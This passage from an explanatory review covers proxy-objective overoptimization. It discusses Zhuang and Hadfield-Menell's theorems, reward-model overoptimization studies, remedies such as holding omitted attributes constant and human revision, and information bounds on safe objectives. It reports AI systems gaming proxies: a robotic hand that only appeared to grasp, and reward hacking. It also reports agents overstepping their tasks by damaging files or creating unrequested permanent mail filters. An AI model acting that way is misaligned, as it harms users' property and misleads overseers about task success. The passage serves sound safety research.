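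Two referees raised their scores after the authors proposed a linear utility function, a convex constraint and a framing closer to present-day problems. The recommendation example has all three, although the theorems remain general. The NeurIPS meta-review still listed the paper's distance from real systems as a concern, but recommended acceptance because the field needed more theory papers that start discussion "by formalizing accepted lore".

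### A different condition, and proxies that omit nothing

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It does not imply that the principal loses, since a high enough floor can prevent that. It also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, because for any u below that bound the set includes every state that resources allow, and there is no limit to those states. Yet overoptimization can happen even when utility has a lower bound. Passing utility through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1 does not change how states rank, but compactness no longer holds.

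His alternative, "Actual Balance", requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a process that settles leaves the principal worse off. In the two-attribute example, the condition fails with a floor of 0.5, where the principal gains, and holds with a floor of −1, where the principal loses. Actual Balance assumes much of its conclusion, since Theorem 1 already puts the attribute at its floor. But designers can try to judge whether the world would be worse than today if this omitted attribute were as low as it could go, even with everything else arranged as well as possible.

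Neth also notes that omitting attributes is only one way to simplify an objective. A designer who cares about αx + βy but does not know the weights may use x + y, which includes both attributes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives like this, which increase with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded and consider its Pareto frontier, the states from which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. They prove that optimizing some such objective leads to a utility of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier has a utility of η or less.

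In the recommendation example, suppose the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The system then raises revenue to about 9.9 and leaves the others at about 1, for a utility of 12.8. This is worse than the 14.1 it reached when the objective ignored diversity and well-being. With floors at zero, though, every state on the frontier is worth at least 10, so wrong weights alone cannot reduce utility below that. Cross and colleagues show that an objective that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly can bring utility to its lowest feasible value only if the feasible set has a shape they call "not terribly natural".

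They prove that harmful objectives exist, but not that designers will end up with one. In their restaurant example, an agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One objective that increases with both leads the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely, while another leads to a sensible compromise. Their model does not include a probability distribution over the objectives that training produces, so they cannot say which is more likely. Theorem 2, by contrast, covers every objective that omits an attribute, provided the floor is low enough.

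### Overoptimization in learned reward models

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimizes this proxy for human preferences. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized a language model's answers against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

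The gold score first rose and then fell. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the gain followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers had moved from the original model's. If α were 2 and β were 0.5, the gain would peak at 2 when d = 2 and disappear by d = 4. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the term that reduces the gain grew more slowly.

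Gao and colleagues remark that these curves look very similar to the ones in the 2020 paper. The mechanism is different, however. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so its score can depend on anything in the text, whereas the recommender's objective left out community well-being. The reward model goes wrong mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. More data can correct that mistake, but better data on revenue would not add well-being to an objective that omits it.

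Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is a limit on how far the answers may move from the original model's. Developers should therefore increase K only about as fast as log M, because a lower limit wastes some of the data and a higher one risks overoptimization. The returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

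Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, while a curve proportional to M explained 57.1 percent. A curve in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

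Both studies treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they cannot detect anything that human judges would miss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe an earlier experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp a ball by judging its attempts, but the hand learned only to look as if it were grasping it.

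## What would keep an incomplete objective from doing harm?

Theorem 2 applies to an agent that pursues one fixed proxy objective indefinitely and may change everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remove each of these conditions in turn and then both together, which gives three remedies. For all three, they assume compactness, a concave U and a convex C. Roughly, each further gain is worth less than the last and takes at least as many resources.

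To compare the remedies, suppose the principal cares about four attributes whose values can add up to at most 4. Utility U is the sum of 1 − exp(−s) over all four, where s is an attribute's value. The proxy objective can include only two of them. The world starts at (0, 0, 0, 4), where utility is 0.98, and the best state is (1, 1, 1, 1), where it is 2.53. Utility's sensitivity to each attribute is exp(−s), so at the start it is 1 for the first three attributes and about 0.02 for the fourth.

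### Holding the omitted attributes constant

The first remedy requires the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer then uses the principal's utility function as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at those values. By Proposition 2, this proxy equals true utility in every state the agent may visit, so increasing the proxy also increases true utility.

In the example, an agent whose objective includes the first and fourth attributes moves two units from the fourth to the first and stops at (2, 0, 0, 2), where utility is 1.73. If the objective includes the first two attributes instead, the agent can do nothing, because the fourth attribute takes up the whole budget and the agent may not change it. The remedy prevents harm in both cases, but how much good it does depends on which attributes the designer picks.

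The remedy also assumes that an agent can hold constant things its objective does not mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the set of such things is "presumably large and unknown" and that the idea will probably remain hard to implement robustly. A NeurIPS referee who welcomed their formal model doubted that the remedy was desirable even if it were easy. If a tree is growing nearby and the objective omits its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy therefore suits only a world in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The referee later wrote that the rebuttal "did not really address" these comments, and the published paper does not discuss the problem.

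As one repair, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 comparing the world with what it would have been without the robot. The robot is then not penalized when the tree grows. But it has to predict a world without itself, which is much harder than remembering a starting state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that measures of impact still work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require the designer to observe the state.

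Today's agents work in messier environments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, 42 percent of which involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Forbidding agents to touch anything outside the project would be impractical, since ordinary tasks such as installing software often require doing so. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to do a one-time mailbox cleanup and created more than 23 permanent filters.

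Developers can also penalise particular harms. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracted points for destructive commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate did not clearly change, though it was only about 10 percent with or without the penalty. In a separate test, training with penalties but no reward for finishing the task reduced success to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalties.

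*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among agents that do each other favours, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5 percent, down from 77.5). In both experiments the designers named the harm in advance, so it was no longer an omitted attribute, and the method would not protect a vase that nobody had thought of.

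A rule that covers all irreversible actions comes closer to the first remedy. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled software tools by their effects, such as whether a tool only reads data or makes an irreversible change. They trained small models to ask the user before any irreversible action, a rule that needs no list of things worth protecting. The models learned to ask when using the tools they trained on, but did so much less often with unfamiliar ones. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

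### Revising the objective

The second remedy lets the agent change attributes that its objective omits, but a human intervenes at regular intervals. Each time, the human sees how the state has changed, then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the agent off. The agent must not obstruct these interventions, a condition the Berkeley group had studied in the off-switch game.

Regular intervention alone does not guarantee a gain. An agent could raise an included attribute by a tiny amount, ε, while lowering an omitted one by 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent's proxy score rises even though it has lowered the omitted attribute by a hundred units to raise the included one by a hundredth of a unit. Such an agent could do more harm than good before the human returns, however soon that is. The best gain the human can guarantee is zero, by switching the agent off immediately (Proposition 3).

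Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" agent, one that does not waste resources. It moves to a state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. An efficient recommender system may still reduce content diversity, but only to increase revenue or engagement.

With an efficient agent, the human should include the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. If these sensitivities are strictly higher than all the others, any small increase in the proxy also increases true utility (Theorem 3), because moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one gains more utility than it loses. This advantage shrinks as the agent continues, because the included attributes become less sensitive and the omitted ones more so. Proposition 4 therefore limits the agent's speed so that it stays within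 the region where Theorem 3 holds until the next revision. The agent can travel no further in that time than its top speed multiplied by the interval between revisions.

At (0, 0, 0, 4) the guarantee fails immediately, because three attributes tie for most sensitive and the objective can include only two. Suppose it includes the first two, and the third can fall below zero. An efficient agent could then take resources from the third attribute instead of the plentiful fourth. Moving 0.1 from the third to the first gains 0.095 and loses 0.105, a net loss of 0.01. Taking the same amount from the fourth would produce a net gain of 0.093, but both moves have the same proxy score.

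From (0, 0, 2, 2), where utility is 1.73, the remedy works for a while. The first two attributes are now the most sensitive, so the objective includes them. If the agent takes resources only from the third attribute and divides them equally between the first two, utility rises to 2.32 at (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 2). There, three attributes tie again and the guarantee ends. The best possible utility is 2.53. If the human is late in revising the objective, the agent continues to (1, 1, 0, 2), where utility is 2.13, and then to (1.5, 1.5, −1, 2), where it is 0.70. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, the frequency of revisions matters even though the agent could reverse these changes.

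The human must also notice what has changed, or frequent checks will help little. In the model, the human sees every attribute, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that users cannot reliably recognise what an agent's actions have done to their files, or recover from the harm.

Developers of language models already revise objectives by collecting judgments of a model's latest answers and retraining the reward model on those judgments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation generally decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training on all the judgments collected so far worked best.

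Models that continued from the previous round's version failed to recover after overoptimising again in the second round. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable method. Restarting a deployed agent would not undo the effects of its earlier actions, so early revision matters more for deployed agents than in this experiment.

### Combining the two remedies

In the third remedy, the human includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective at each revision, and the agent holds all the others constant. This process converges to the best feasible state (Proposition 5). Utility rises with each exchange until all the sensitivities are equal, because any difference between them allows another gain. Since U is concave and C is convex, a state with equal sensitivities and no unused resources is the best one.

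Starting from (0, 0, 0, 4), three exchanges are enough:

| State | Utility | Sensitivities | Next exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.98 | 1, 1, 1, 0.02 | fourth to first |
| (2, 0, 0, 2) | 1.73 | 0.14, 1, 1, 0.14 | first to second |
| (1, 1, 0, 2) | 2.13 | 0.37, 0.37, 1, 0.14 | fourth to third |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.53 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 | none |

Ties are no longer a problem, because the agent cannot take resources from an omitted attribute. A late revision wastes time but does no harm, since Proposition 2 applies between revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that combining the two remedies requires the assumptions of both, and that each remedy is difficult to implement.

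The referee who raised the growing tree also objected that nobody can pick out the most sensitive attributes without knowing the true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could give it to the agent. In the model, the human knows U but can't give all of it to the agent, because the objective has room for only J attributes. But as the referee noted, real people are often unaware of what they care about most. The human would also need to know C, which determines how much of one attribute must be given up for another. The referee asked for a discussion of ways to approximate the sensitivities, but the published paper doesn't include one.

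Simple comparisons could supply some of this information. The operator of a recommender system might not be able to write down U, but could say whether a little more diversity would be worth a little less revenue. If the two changes use equal resources, the answer shows which attribute is more sensitive. With four attributes, four comparisons identify the most and least sensitive: two between pairs, one between the winners and one between the losers. The agent could then make a small exchange and ask again. Another referee described Theorem 3 as something like a step of gradient descent. Gradient descent improves a result by following the local slope, which doesn't require knowing the whole function.

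Comparisons would still require knowing which exchanges are feasible and listing the attributes. Someone who forgot about vases when writing the objective may forget them again when answering questions, and remember them only after one breaks.

The referee who raised the growing tree also said the submission claimed that interaction was necessary, and objected that the results show only that it is sufficient. The first remedy supports the objection, since it can raise utility without any interaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's published abstract makes the weaker claim that "some degree of interactivity is desirable" in one theoretical scenario.

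### How much information a safe objective needs

If nobody revises the objective, the designer has to put enough information into it at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much is enough for objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. They measure this information as the mutual information between the true reward function and the proxy, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Designers must supply at least that many bits, whether they write code or collect human judgments.

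Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. A robot running an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result from a highly capable agent whose objective contains no information about the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

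Their first theorem states that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least D/p bits. D measures how far the threshold is from the second baseline, with a margin for variation, and it grows as that baseline approaches zero. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is divided by p because the designer does not know which safe outcomes will be attainable, and the objective therefore has to identify many of them.

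If the threshold is 0.5 and the second baseline, including its margin, is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is practical. Marklund and colleagues get an impractical amount in their example of a coding agent because they assume that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. These assumptions are rough, so the theorem alone does not show that specifying a safe objective is impractical.

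The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same reward. The authors argue that this helps little, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Without that assumption, a large group would be easier to reach, and the designer would need fewer alternatives. People also generalise from one group to another, which neither theorem allows.

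In the 2020 model, harm comes from omitted attributes that compete for resources, and this harm can be unlimited. The model of Marklund and colleagues has no attributes or resource limits, and true reward always lies between −1 and 1. Its proxy can account for everything in an outcome and still be wrong about the unusual outcomes that only a capable agent can reach. Their result therefore covers objectives that omit nothing, but it depends on statistical assumptions about rewards that Theorem 2 does not require.

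Both results concern a fixed objective that the agent optimises fully. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works but leave the analysis to future research. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating can help, though only for agents that are efficient and slow enough, or that don't change the attributes omitted from the objective.

### Limiting capability

A designer who cannot supply enough information can instead limit how strongly the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy that fits within them does better than the harmless first baseline if the agent is suitably restricted. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The restriction is a penalty, subtracted from the agent's proxy reward, for departing from the baseline policies. The result requires only that some of those policies have a chance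 of being better than others. It does not identify the right proxy or penalty, and the gain may be tiny. Developers already use similar restrictions when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a lower bound on the improvement. They start from a reference policy and suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r in the situations it visits. If a new policy raises average proxy reward by g, the true improvement is at least

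r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Rewards are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. With r = 0.6 and g = 1, the lower bound on improvement is 0.2 if χ² is 1.25. If χ² is 5, the bound is −1, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy.

Using the bound requires an estimate of r, which is hard to obtain because the true reward is hidden. It also gives no guarantee for actions the reference policy never takes, where the proxy and true reward may differ without limit. Those actions may include the most valuable ones. Marklund and colleagues point out that outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how. If the agent has to stay close to what people already know how to do, it is less likely to find the cure.
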